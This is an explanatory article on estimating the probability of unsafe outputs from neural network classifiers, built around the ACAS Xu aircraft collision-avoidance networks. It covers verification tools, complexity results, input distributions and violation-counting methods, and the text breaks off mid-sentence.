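# Estimating the Probability of Unsafe Outputs from Neural Network Classifiers in Aviation and Other Safety-Critical Uses

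## Aircraft classifiers, safety properties and the limits of a yes-or-no check

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of outputs, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "turn left" or "carry on" for a traffic situation. A training procedure, rather than hand-written rules, shapes its behavior by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs match a set of examples. Engineers then rely on it for inputs that no example covered, and when the output can steer an aircraft, they want some assurance about those inputs. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, provides either a proof that no input within stated limits leads to a forbidden output or an example of an input that does. Quantitative verification determines or estimates how large the set of bad inputs is, or how probable it is that the classifier will receive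 one, as a number between 0 and 1. Converting that number into accidents per flight hour takes much more work, and nobody has settled how low it would have to be for a regulator to accept the network.

### From inputs to a choice

A network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds a single number. The first layer holds the input. To fill in a unit of the next layer, the program multiplies every number in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. In the layers between input and output, known as hidden layers, one more step follows: if the sum is negative, the program replaces it with zero. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and its formula is ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a hidden layer i, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the whole operation as

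V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_i is the list of numbers in the layer, W_i the grid of weights and B_i the list of biases.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. For the inputs 1 and 0, the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 5 and −1. ReLU keeps the 5 and changes the −1 to 0. A final weighted sum gives the output, −5.

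Without the ReLU step, the layers would combine into one linear formula, and the network would be easy to check. ReLU makes the network piecewise linear, so the output follows one linear formula until a hidden sum crosses zero, then follows a different one.

A classifier computes a numerical score for each possible answer and selects one by a fixed rule, usually the highest score. For example, the network in *MUC-G4* (2025) that reads handwritten digits takes 784 pixel values, computes ten scores and reports the digit with the highest score. The aircraft networks in the next few pages instead choose the answer with the lowest score.

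### The ACAS Xu networks

Regulators require large commercial aircraft to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a family of successors called ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu compares the positions and speeds of the drone (the "ownship") and another aircraft (the "intruder") and issues a turning advisory.

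Before using a neural network, its designers described an encounter as a decision problem in which each action changes the odds of what happens next. They computed the best action for every situation by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the outcomes, and stored the resulting scores in a very large table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the horizontal part of the table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it still covered 120 million situations, with five scores for each, and needed over 2 GB. That was too large for the hardware in certified avionics, which could have held something under 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

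A neural network that imitated the table needed only 2.4 MB but was about fifty times slower than looking up a value, so Julian and colleagues divided the job among 45 small networks. Each one handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs.

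| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

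The five outputs are the scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units each, 300 in all, and chooses the advisory with the lowest score. These details describe the networks that Katz and colleagues used, which have since become the common benchmark. The networks in Julian and colleagues' 2018 paper have 45 units per layer and choose the advisory with the highest score. Even the benchmark networks come in two versions, one of which expects rescaled inputs, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which networks and conventions each paper used.

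The networks imitated the table well on average. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters, and the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with their final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

These are research networks, and none appear to be flying in service. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, a white paper from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, said that the FAA was then "currently exploring" the 45-network design, and Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented". Development of ACAS Xu has continued since. Minutes from RTCA (2021), the American body that writes avionics standards,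 show that its committee sent the ACAS Xu standard forward for publication, and EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) is the European edition of the same standard. In April 2026 the drone company Reliable Robotics announced that it had finished flight tests of a system based on ACAS X, while the FAA was still finalizing its certification standards for such equipment. None of these developments shows that a neural network is in use on aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that "modern implementations compress the table using deep neural networks", but no regulator or manufacturer appears to have announced one in service. The 45 networks are now used mainly as a test case for verification methods, as in *MUC-G4* in 2025.

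### What a safety property says

Ten million simulated encounters are still a finite sample of a continuous space. Testing can find a bad input but cannot show that there are none, as Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, of Honeywell, point out in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). To prove anything about all inputs, one must first specify exactly what the network must do and in which part of the input space.

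A safety property has two parts. The precondition defines a region of inputs, and the postcondition is the requirement that the output must meet for every input in that region. A violation is an input in the region whose output breaks the postcondition.

Katz and colleagues drew up ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The second has become a favourite of later researchers, because so many of the networks fail it. In words: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not receive the highest score. As a formula, with y for the scores:

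if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60,
then y_COC < max(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

COC stands for clear of conflict, and the other four labels stand for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The precondition describes an intruder more than nine nautical miles away, moving at no more than about 36 knots, while the ownship flies at 678 knots or more. The angles θ and ψ can take any value. Together with the limits in the table above, these conditions define a five-dimensional box that takes up about 1/5,000 of the input space by volume.

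The lowest score wins, so the highest score marks the worst of the five options. Property 2 is therefore quite a modest demand. When a slow aircraft is nine miles off, the network does not have to choose "the way is clear", but it must not rank that answer last. A network that violates the property advises the drone to make a turn that it almost certainly does not need. That is a nuisance, and perhaps a hazard to other traffic, but it is much less serious than a collision.

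Property 2 applies to 36 of the 45 networks, all except the nine used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network and a property and looks for a violation. Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, was the first to do this for networks of the size of ACAS Xu. It encodes the search as a set of constraints. For property 2, these are the three inequalities of the precondition, four more that require y_COC to be at least as high as each of the other scores, and the equations that tie the network's outputs to its inputs. (Marzari and colleagues, like many others in the field, write the undesired condition directly into the postcondition, which leads to the same search.) If some input satisfies all the constraints, the verifier returns SAT, for "satisfiable", along with that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it returns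 UNSAT, and the property holds throughout the region.

Without the ReLU units, this would be a routine job for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. But each ReLU unit is either active, passing its sum through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. A naive solver would solve a separate linear problem for every combination of these states, and with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

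Reluplex (the name joins "ReLU" and "simplex") delays deciding whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive. It gives every unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. The simplex steps look for values that fit the linear constraints, and the program then repairs the inconsistent pairs one by one. It splits the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other, only after it has had to repair the same pair five times. It also narrows each variable's range as it runs, and a unit whose sum can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, no further splits were needed.

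Reluplex still needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove that 41 networks comply with the first of the ten properties, and it ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues add that the program calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs fall slightly short of a mathematical guarantee.

The slowness has a theoretical side. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if anyone who receives a solution can check it quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The argument starts from a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write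 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate a clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. "Not c" is 1 − c. A final unit adds the results, and for n clauses the sum reaches n only when every clause is true. So a verifier that could always determine quickly whether this network can output n would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

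Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in both halves of the proof. For example, the original argument for membership in NP relies on running a proposed input through the network, but never shows that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange replace the input with a list of which units are active and which are inactive. Once that list is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. Their version also shows that the difficulty comes from the combinations of unit states. The problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

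NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and particular networks can be much easier to check. For networks of this size, getting a yes-or-no answer now takes little time. Reluplex took about 39 minutes on average for each network it found to violate property 2. Marzari and colleagues ran a newer verifier, α-β-CROWN, on three such networks, and it took about eight seconds for each. It proved that two others comply in less than a minute and a half each.

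### Thirty-four identical answers

Marzari and colleagues report that property 2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks. Katz and colleagues had earlier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies. One of the 34 is in doubt, because α-β-CROWN found no violation in it. Even if the counts are off by one or two, nearly every network to which the property applies violates it, and for each of these the verifier returns the same answer, along with one counterexample.

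An UNSAT answer settles the property, because it means there are no violations. A SAT answer shows that at least one violation exists, but not how common violations are. One network might break the rule only in a part of the region so small that no flight would ever enter it, and another might break it across half the region, yet a verifier would return SAT for both. The counterexample does not help much in telling them apart, because it is just the first violation the search found.

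A SAT result also doesn't settle what engineers should do. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were later judged "acceptable behavior" because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep receiving turn advisories after the intruder no longer matters. Property 8 requires that, after a "weak left" and with a large vertical separation, the network either repeat that advisory or declare the way clear. It also came back SAT, but the counterexample matched a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The verifier returned the same answer for both properties, and people who knew the system supplied the reasons for accepting one failure and repairing the other.

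Several questions remain open for each of the 34 networks, and Marzari and colleagues give most of them as reasons to count violations instead of only detecting one. The first is how many violations there are or, in a continuous space, what share of the region they fill (the violation rate). The second is how likely a drone in service is to encounter one, since real traffic is not spread evenly over the region. The third is which of two failing networks is better, and whether it would still be better under a different property. The last is what engineers should do about the violations they find. They could retrain the network, block the bad outputs while it runs, monitor for the inputs that cause them, or accept them in order to have a table that fits into 3 MB.

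## What a probability of unsafe output means

Of the questions left open for the failing networks, the share of the region that violations fill is the easiest to make exact. Marzari and colleagues call it the violation rate and define it as one count divided by another:

violation rate = (inputs in the region that break the rule) ÷ (all inputs in the region).

A continuous region holds infinitely many inputs, so counting requires a grid. Marzari and colleagues see no practical loss in using one, because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits anyway.

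Their worked example uses the tiny network described earlier, which turned the inputs 1 and 0 into −5. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output must never fall below 0. With a step of 0.01, each input has 101 possible values, so the region holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, which gives a violation rate of 87.7%.

The violation count means little by itself because it depends on the grid. Halving the step would give 40,401 points and roughly four times as many violations, but the violation rate would barely change. As the grid becomes finer, the rate approaches the volume of the violating part divided by the volume of the whole region. A coarse grid can miss a thin violating part that lies entirely between its points.

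The rate can also serve as a probability. If someone picks one of the 10,201 points at random, with equal chance, the pick is a violation with probability 87.7%. In ten such picks, eight or more will be violations about 89% of the time. These figures depend on every point being equally likely. With the same network and rule, the probability of a violation would be zero if inputs came only from the 1,250 points where the network complies, and one if they came only from the other 8,951.

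### Adding the input distribution

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, therefore start from three ingredients: a network, a rule and an input distribution. They express the rule as a function s(x) that is zero or higher exactly when the input x is a violation. For property 2, which forbids the network to rank "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is distant and slow, one can write

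s(x) = y_COC − max(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

The input distribution enters as a density p(x), which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. The violation probability is then

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx.

The term 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the density over the violating inputs only. If p is uniform, meaning constant across the region, the result is the violation rate.

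An UNSAT answer from a verifier makes this integral zero whatever p is, so the proof that no violations exist stays valid even if the engineers were wrong about the traffic. A probability above zero depends on p and may be wrong if they were. A probability of zero does not prove that there are no violations, because p may put no weight on the inputs where they occur.

As Mangal, Nori and Orso explain in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, a trained network is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and the randomness lies in the process that generates the inputs. Given the same distance, angles and speeds, an ACAS Xu network computes the same five scores every time. A violation probability of 1% therefore means that 1% of the inputs the network receives are ones on which it always fails, and that it never fails on the rest. Training does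 involve chance, which Mangal and colleagues give as a reason not to expect flawless behavior over the whole input space, but training is over before anyone verifies the network.

Failures tend to come in runs because they occur in fixed regions of the input space, and the geometry of an encounter changes little from one moment to the next. A drone that enters a violating region may therefore receive several bad advisories in a row. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, assume that successive inputs are independent. This assumption is reasonable for their example of face photographs uploaded by different users, but much less so for an aircraft in flight.

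### Numbers that look similar

Test-set error is the share of labelled examples that a classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues define a "probability of misclassification per input" with the same integral as above, except that the event is a wrong label instead of a broken rule. Test-set error estimates this probability, provided that the test set represents the inputs the classifier will meet in service. Measuring it requires the right answer for each example, whereas checking property 2 at an input requires only the five scores. A network with low error can still violate a safety property. The ACAS Xu networks matched the lookup table closely in simulated encounters, yet nearly all of those to which property 2 applies violate it for at least one input.

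Another common measure is the distance from a given input to the nearest violation. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, use the maximum safe radius, which is the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the class stays the same. Katz and colleagues found lower and upper bounds on this radius for one ACAS Xu input. The advisory stayed the same for all changes of up to 0.025 in each input variable, but some change of up to 0.05 altered it.

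Webb and colleagues point out that such a distance is a poor guide to how common violations are. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two classifiers and a disc of inputs around the same point. The classifier whose nearest error is farther from the point gets most of the disc wrong, while the other gets most of it right. An attacker could fool the second classifier with a smaller change, but random noise spread over the disc is more likely to cause an error in the first. In practice the two measures often agree. Baluta and colleagues found that the largest disturbance at which errors stay rare correlates strongly with the distances that well-known attack programs find.

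Many image classifiers output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class, but a score of 0.98 does not necessarily mean a 98% chance of being right. The score is an output for a single input, and it can be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, where the network can be confident and wrong, from what they call uncertainty examples, where the network is unsure about something that any person would recognize. They imagine a car that hands control back to its driver in a situation so simple that the driver, trusting the system to cope, has stopped paying attention. The ACAS Xu scores don't even resemble probabilities. The first of Katz and colleagues' ten properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500.

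Local robustness is the most closely related measure. It concerns how likely the predicted class is to change when a small random disturbance is added to a chosen input. Webb and colleagues treat this as a special case of their integral, with p uniform over a small ball around, say, the image of a digit. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε under the input distribution. Robustness, however, compares the network's output with its own answer at the starting point, whether or not that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture, which is perfectly robust but unreliable. Similarly, an ACAS Xu network that advised a strong left turn and ranked "clear of conflict" last throughout the region of property 2 would be perfectly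 robust inside that region but have a violation probability of one there.

### Three choices of input distribution

Marzari and colleagues use a uniform distribution for the ACAS Xu networks. They estimate that network 2,2, which handles cases where the previous advisory was "weak left" and loss of vertical separation is one second away, violates property 2 in between 1.06% and 4.81% of the region the property covers. A uniform distribution needs no traffic data and anyone can reproduce it, but it is still an assumption, and sometimes an odd one. The ACAS Xu inputs include distance and direction, so a uniform distribution gives the nearest thousand feet the same weight as the farthest thousand, although the outer ring covers about 120 times as much area. If the inputs gave the intruder's position as two map coordinates instead, a uniform distribution would produce a different violation rate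 for the same behavior. The difference is small for property 2, which covers only a narrow band of distances, but could be large for property 8, which covers all of them.

The size of the region matters too. The box for property 2 takes up about 1/5,000 of the input space, so a violation rate of 5% inside the box corresponds to about 1/100,000 of the whole space. Real drones would hardly ever enter the box, since it only covers ownship speeds above the speed of sound at sea level.

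A second choice is to model sensor noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each variable of a fixed input. For network 2,2 and property 2, they prove that the violation probability lies between 0.8% and 7.6%. This range overlaps with the uniform estimate but describes a different quantity, the probability that measurement error leads to a violation when the fixed input is the true situation. It doesn't measure how often that situation arises.

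The probability also depends heavily on the quality of the sensor. Suppose the network's output is unsafe whenever the measured distance exceeds the intruder's true distance by 200 feet or more. If the measurement error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 feet, the output is unsafe 2.3% of the time. Halving the standard deviation lowers this to about 0.003% for the same network.

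The third choice, the operational profile, is the distribution of inputs that the network really receives in service. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into m small cells and combine them in a weighted sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

Here λ is the overall probability of misclassification, λ₁ is the probability of an error given that the input lies in cell 1, and Op₁ is the probability that the input lies in that cell. The same sum works for violations. Suppose that 99% of a drone's inputs come from a kind of encounter in which the network breaks a rule once in 10,000 inputs, and 1% from a kind in which it breaks one once in ten. The overall violation probability is 0.11%, whereas giving the two kinds equal weight would yield 5%.

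Zhao and colleagues tried this on a two-input problem that Siemens Mobility had set as a challenge. They used 250 × 250 cells, small enough that each should have only one correct answer. They estimated the profile by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. Some cells contained no data, so they took the classifier's own majority vote there as the correct answer. If the classifier was wrong throughout such a cell, this method would have counted no errors in it. Dividing five inputs equally finely would give almost a trillion cells, nearly all of them without data.

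For aircraft, the profile would be built from records of real traffic or from simulated encounters designed to resemble it. Katz and colleagues mention earlier certification work that tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Neither of the two sets of ACAS Xu figures above uses such a profile, so an operator can't use either set to determine how often a drone in service would violate property 2.

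### Small regions with heavy traffic

A low violation rate gives the least protection when the violations lie where encounters are most common. In a grid of 10,201 points, one violating point is a violation rate of about 0.01%. If one encounter in twenty falls at that point, the violation probability is 5%, about 500 times the violation rate. Encounters can cluster in a tiny part of the input space because aircraft approaching the same runway fly similar headings at similar speeds.

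The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table that lists situations on a grid, regardless of how often each situation occurs. This training gives no particular protection against errors in common situations. A network could fit the table well almost everywhere but poorly on a busy approach path. Measuring the volume of the violating region, however precisely, would not reveal this. A violating region could also be large even though no aircraft ever enters it.

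### When the profile is unknown or changes

The profile is an estimate at best. Baluta and colleagues note that a network in use may face inputs from an unknown distribution. Zhao and colleagues' main assumption is that the available data are a random sample of the inputs in service, but they acknowledge that this is often false. Developers usually collect similar numbers of training examples for each class because they want good performance on all of them. They may also not know the profile when they train the network, or may expect it to change.

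Such a change is called distribution shift. In the example with two kinds of encounter, a new flight route might raise the share of the riskier kind from 1% to 5%. The violation probability would then rise from 0.11% to 0.51%, even though the network had not changed. The original figure, even if mathematically proven, would still be correct for the original distribution but not for the encounters the drone now faces.

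How tightly we can bound the error caused by a distribution shift depends on what we know about the shift. If the assumed and real distributions never differ by more than d in the probability of any event, the computed violation probability is off by at most d. When the claimed probability is one in a million, this bound helps only if d is about that small too. A limit on ratios is more useful. If the probability density of every input in service is at most k times its density in the assumed distribution, the true violation probability is at most k times the computed one. But no such k exists if the drone can meet situations to which the analyst assigned zero probability.

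*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes robustness to real-world shifts as "less studied" than robustness to artificial disturbances. Its benchmark for such shifts uses handwritten digits, which a second network distorts by shearing.

In aviation, the network also influences which inputs it receives. When a drone follows an advisory and turns, the next input depends on that turn, so a replacement network may face a different mix of situations from the one it replaced. If someone deliberately chooses inputs to cause a failure, a distribution based on ordinary traffic no longer applies, and the distance to the nearest violation is more relevant than the probability of unsafe output. Mangal and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that inputs come from a non-adversarial distribution.

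### From a broken rule to a hazard

Even with a perfect profile, a violation probability is the chance that the network breaks a rule, which may or may not be a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm. In the original paper on the ACAS Xu properties, Katz and colleagues sort them into three groups, which concern unnecessary turns, inconsistent alerts, and strong alerts when the loss of vertical separation is still far off. Violating property 2, for example, leads to a needless turn, which does not by itself cause a collision. The paper therefore does not support Webb and colleagues' statement that violations "correspond to events causing collisions" as a general description.

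The violation rate for property 2 counts only some of the needless manoeuvres. A network advises a turn whenever "clear of conflict" is not its best-ranked option, but it violates property 2 only when that option ranks last. If the option ranks second, for example, the drone turns but the network still satisfies property 2. Marzari and colleagues' lower estimate of 1.06% for network 2,2 is therefore also a lower estimate for the share of the region in which the network advises a turn. The real share may be much larger, given the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory.

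Li and colleagues describe property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best action, which would make the sensible answer unsafe. The mistake is probably in the description, not the computation. They report that one of the networks they tested, which handles cases where the previous advisory was already "clear of conflict", complies with a probability of at least 98%. Under the rule as described, a network that correctly left the drone on its course would have failed almost everywhere.

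Property 3 covers a situation much closer to a collision, with an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship. It requires that "clear of conflict" is not the best-ranked option. At the speeds in the precondition, the aircraft would close that distance in less than a second. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they tested comply. Adding up violations of both properties would hide the fact that nearly every network breaks the rule about a nuisance, but none of those tested breaks the rule whose violation could contribute to a collision. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic lights, where classifying red as green is a safety problem but the opposite error only affects performance.

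Webb and colleagues suggest that the input distribution could also reflect how damaging different violations are. That would give more weight to serious violations, but the result would no longer be the probability that a violation occurs. Estimating probability and severity separately makes both easier to check.

Rare failures can also be unacceptable if they are severe. Mangal and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. For a collision-avoidance system, the inputs that matter most are all very unlikely, because aircraft spend almost none of their flying time on a collision course. A network that failed in every head-on encounter would still have a tiny violation probability when that probability is averaged over all flying time. A useful probability for property 3 has to be conditional on such an encounter,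 and the frequency of these encounters has to be estimated separately.

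## Computing exact probabilities and guaranteed bounds

The tiny network with 8,951 violations has only 10,201 grid points, so a program could count its violations by trying every point. This soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With a step of 0.001, two inputs ranging from 0 to 1 give about a million points, and five give about 10¹⁵. A verifier doesn't have to try each point, because a single proof covers a whole box of points, however many it contains. Marzari and colleagues use this to turn an ordinary yes-or-no verifier into a tool that counts violations.

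### Exact counting

The counter calls the verifier up to twice for each box. The first call searches for a violation. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the whole box complies and adds nothing to the total. If it returns SAT, a second call, with the postcondition negated, searches for an input that complies. If that call returns UNSAT, every input in the box is a violation, and the counter adds the box's size to the total. If both calls return SAT, the counter cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. The violation rate is the total divided by the size of the region.

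Suppose that a network has one input between 0 and 1 and breaks its rule whenever the input exceeds 0.7. The full range is mixed, meaning that it contains both compliant and violating inputs, so the counter cuts it at 0.5. The lower half is compliant, but the upper half is still mixed, so the counter cuts it at 0.75. Every input above 0.75 is a violation. The piece between 0.5 and 0.75 is still mixed, and a cut at 0.625 separates off another compliant piece. After these three cuts, the violation rate must lie between 25% and 37.5%, with only the inputs between 0.625 and 0.75 undecided. If the inputs lie on a grid, the cutting must eventually end, because a box containing a single point cannot be mixed.

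The method works with any verifier that always reaches an answer. Marzari and colleagues warn that the count can be too high if the verifier sometimes fails to find a proof.

Most of the computation takes place near the boundary between compliant and violating inputs. Boxes far from the boundary need only one or two verifier calls, but the counter has to split every box that the boundary crosses, often down to single grid points. On a grid with a step of 0.001, the boundary passes through roughly a thousand cells when there are two inputs and it is a curve, and roughly 10¹² cells when there are five inputs and it is a four-dimensional surface.

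On a desktop computer, exact counting took 196 to 234 minutes for three randomly generated networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. It did not finish within 24 hours for the networks with five or ten inputs, or for any of the 34 ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues list as violating property 2.

### Why counting is harder than searching

A faster computer or a better verifier would help, but counting violations is also hard in theory. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P complete"). An NP problem involves deciding whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem involves counting the solutions. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

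Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count is above zero exactly when there is a solution, and it can be much harder. If every clause in a logical formula has only two entries, such as "a or not b", a computer can quickly decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all, but counting the choices that do is #P-complete. The NP-completeness of verification is therefore not enough to prove that counting is #P-complete, and Marzari and colleagues need one more step.

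They reuse the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT formula, which outputs n only when all n clauses are true. Each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one input of ones and zeros. Counting the inputs for which the network outputs n therefore counts the formula's solutions, a problem that Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 is #P-complete.

The proof excludes input values between 0 and 1 because they could add to the count without matching any solution. For example, if a and b were both one half and c were 0, the sum in the ReLU formula for "a or b or c" would still reach 1, and the network would evaluate the clause as true. The conclusion still holds for the general problem because a grid with a step of 1 is a special case of it, and a problem is at least as hard as its special cases.

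This is again a worst-case result, so it does not prove that exact counting is hard for the ACAS Xu networks in particular. The evidence for that is the 24-hour timeouts, which come from one algorithm using one verifier.

### An approximate count from random paths

Marzari and colleagues' second method, CountingProVe, counts the violations in a single small box and scales up the result. It first attempts an exact count of the whole region but stops if this takes more than a fraction of a second. It then draws random inputs, keeps the violations, and finds their median value for one input variable. A cut at the median leaves about half of the violations on each side, even if one side is much bigger. The program keeps one side, chosen at random with equal probability, and discards the other. It repeats this with one variable after another until the remaining box is small enough for an exact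 count.

If r is the violation rate in the final box, s the number of cuts, and α₁ to α_s the share of the box that each cut kept, the estimate for the whole region is

estimate = 2^(s−β) × r × α₁ × α₂ × … × α_s.

The factors α convert the rate in the final box into a share of the whole region. The factor 2^s makes up for the violations in the discarded halves, and 2^(−β) deliberately reduces the result, where β is a small number the user chooses.

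In an example that ignores β, a region has 1,000 grid points and 80 violations. Three perfect cuts produce eight possible final boxes with ten violations each, so the estimate from any box is 8 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 8%, which is correct. If the medians are poor, one box might hold 4 violations and another 16, which would give estimates of 3.2% and 12.8%. The estimates then vary, but their average is still exactly 8% because the program reaches each of the eight boxes with probability 1/8.

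That fact carries the proof. With the reduction included, the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true violation rate. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, concerns quantities that are never negative: the chance that such a quantity reaches or exceeds a value a is at most its average divided by a. Setting a equal to the true rate gives

P(estimate > true rate) ≤ (2^(−β) × true rate) ÷ true rate = 2^(−β).

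The program repeats the procedure t times independently and keeps the lowest estimate. The lowest estimate is too high only if all t estimates are too high, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). It is therefore a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), no matter how well the cuts worked.

Marzari and colleagues set β to 0.02 and t to 350. The reduction is then only 1.4%, and the proof guarantees little for a single run, whose estimate could be too high with a probability of up to 98.6%. Over 350 runs, βt is 7, so the probability of error falls to at most 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, and the lower bound is correct with a probability of at least 99.2%. A larger β needs fewer runs but gives looser bounds. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, 350 runs with β = 0.02 took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. Five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and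 gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35%.

The upper end of these intervals comes from running the same program on the opposite rule, which yields a lower bound on the share of compliant inputs. Subtracting that bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues attach the same confidence level to the whole interval as to each end, which is slightly too high. Each end can be wrong with a probability of up to 1/128, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one end is wrong is at most the sum, 2/128. The proof therefore supports 98.4% confidence for the whole interval, not the 99% in their results. Raising t from 350 to 383 would restore 99%. The true reliability is probably higher, because Markov's inequality gives a very loose bound. All three intervals that they could check against an exact count contained the right value.

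A more serious limitation is that, with these settings, the method cannot produce an upper bound on the violation rate below 1.4%. Even if a network has no violations and every cut is perfect, the reduction lowers the estimate of its compliant share from 100% to 98.6%. For five ACAS Xu networks that comply with property 3, Marzari and colleagues obtained upper bounds between 2.3% and 2.9%. Lowering the smallest possible bound to one in a million would require a β of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and keeping βt at 7 would then take almost five million runs instead of 350.

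CountingProVe needed about two hours for each network with five inputs and five hours for the one with ten inputs, where exact counting had failed to finish in a day. The two programs used different verifiers, but that explains little of the difference in running time. When Marzari and colleagues swapped the verifier inside CountingProVe on a two-input network, the time only fell from 60 to 50 minutes. Each of the 34 ACAS Xu networks took about four hours. The intervals, all between 0% and 5.3%, are 2.8 percentage points wide on average.

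These intervals are confidence bounds. The program makes random choices, so the endpoints vary slightly between runs, and a small share of runs may give an interval that doesn't contain the true probability. The remaining methods are designed to give guaranteed bounds, which carry no such risk, though one of them falls back on sampling in practice.

### Replacing volume with probability

Both of Marzari and colleagues' programs give every grid point the same weight. For a different input distribution, the size of each box has to give way to its probability mass, which is the probability that an input falls inside it. In the example with one input, suppose that higher values are more common and the density is p(x) = 2x. The compliant pieces found so far cover the range from 0 to 0.625 and have a mass of 0.625², or 39.1%. The violating piece above 0.75 has a mass of 1 − 0.75², or 43.8%. The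 violation probability must therefore lie between 43.8% and 60.9%. In general,

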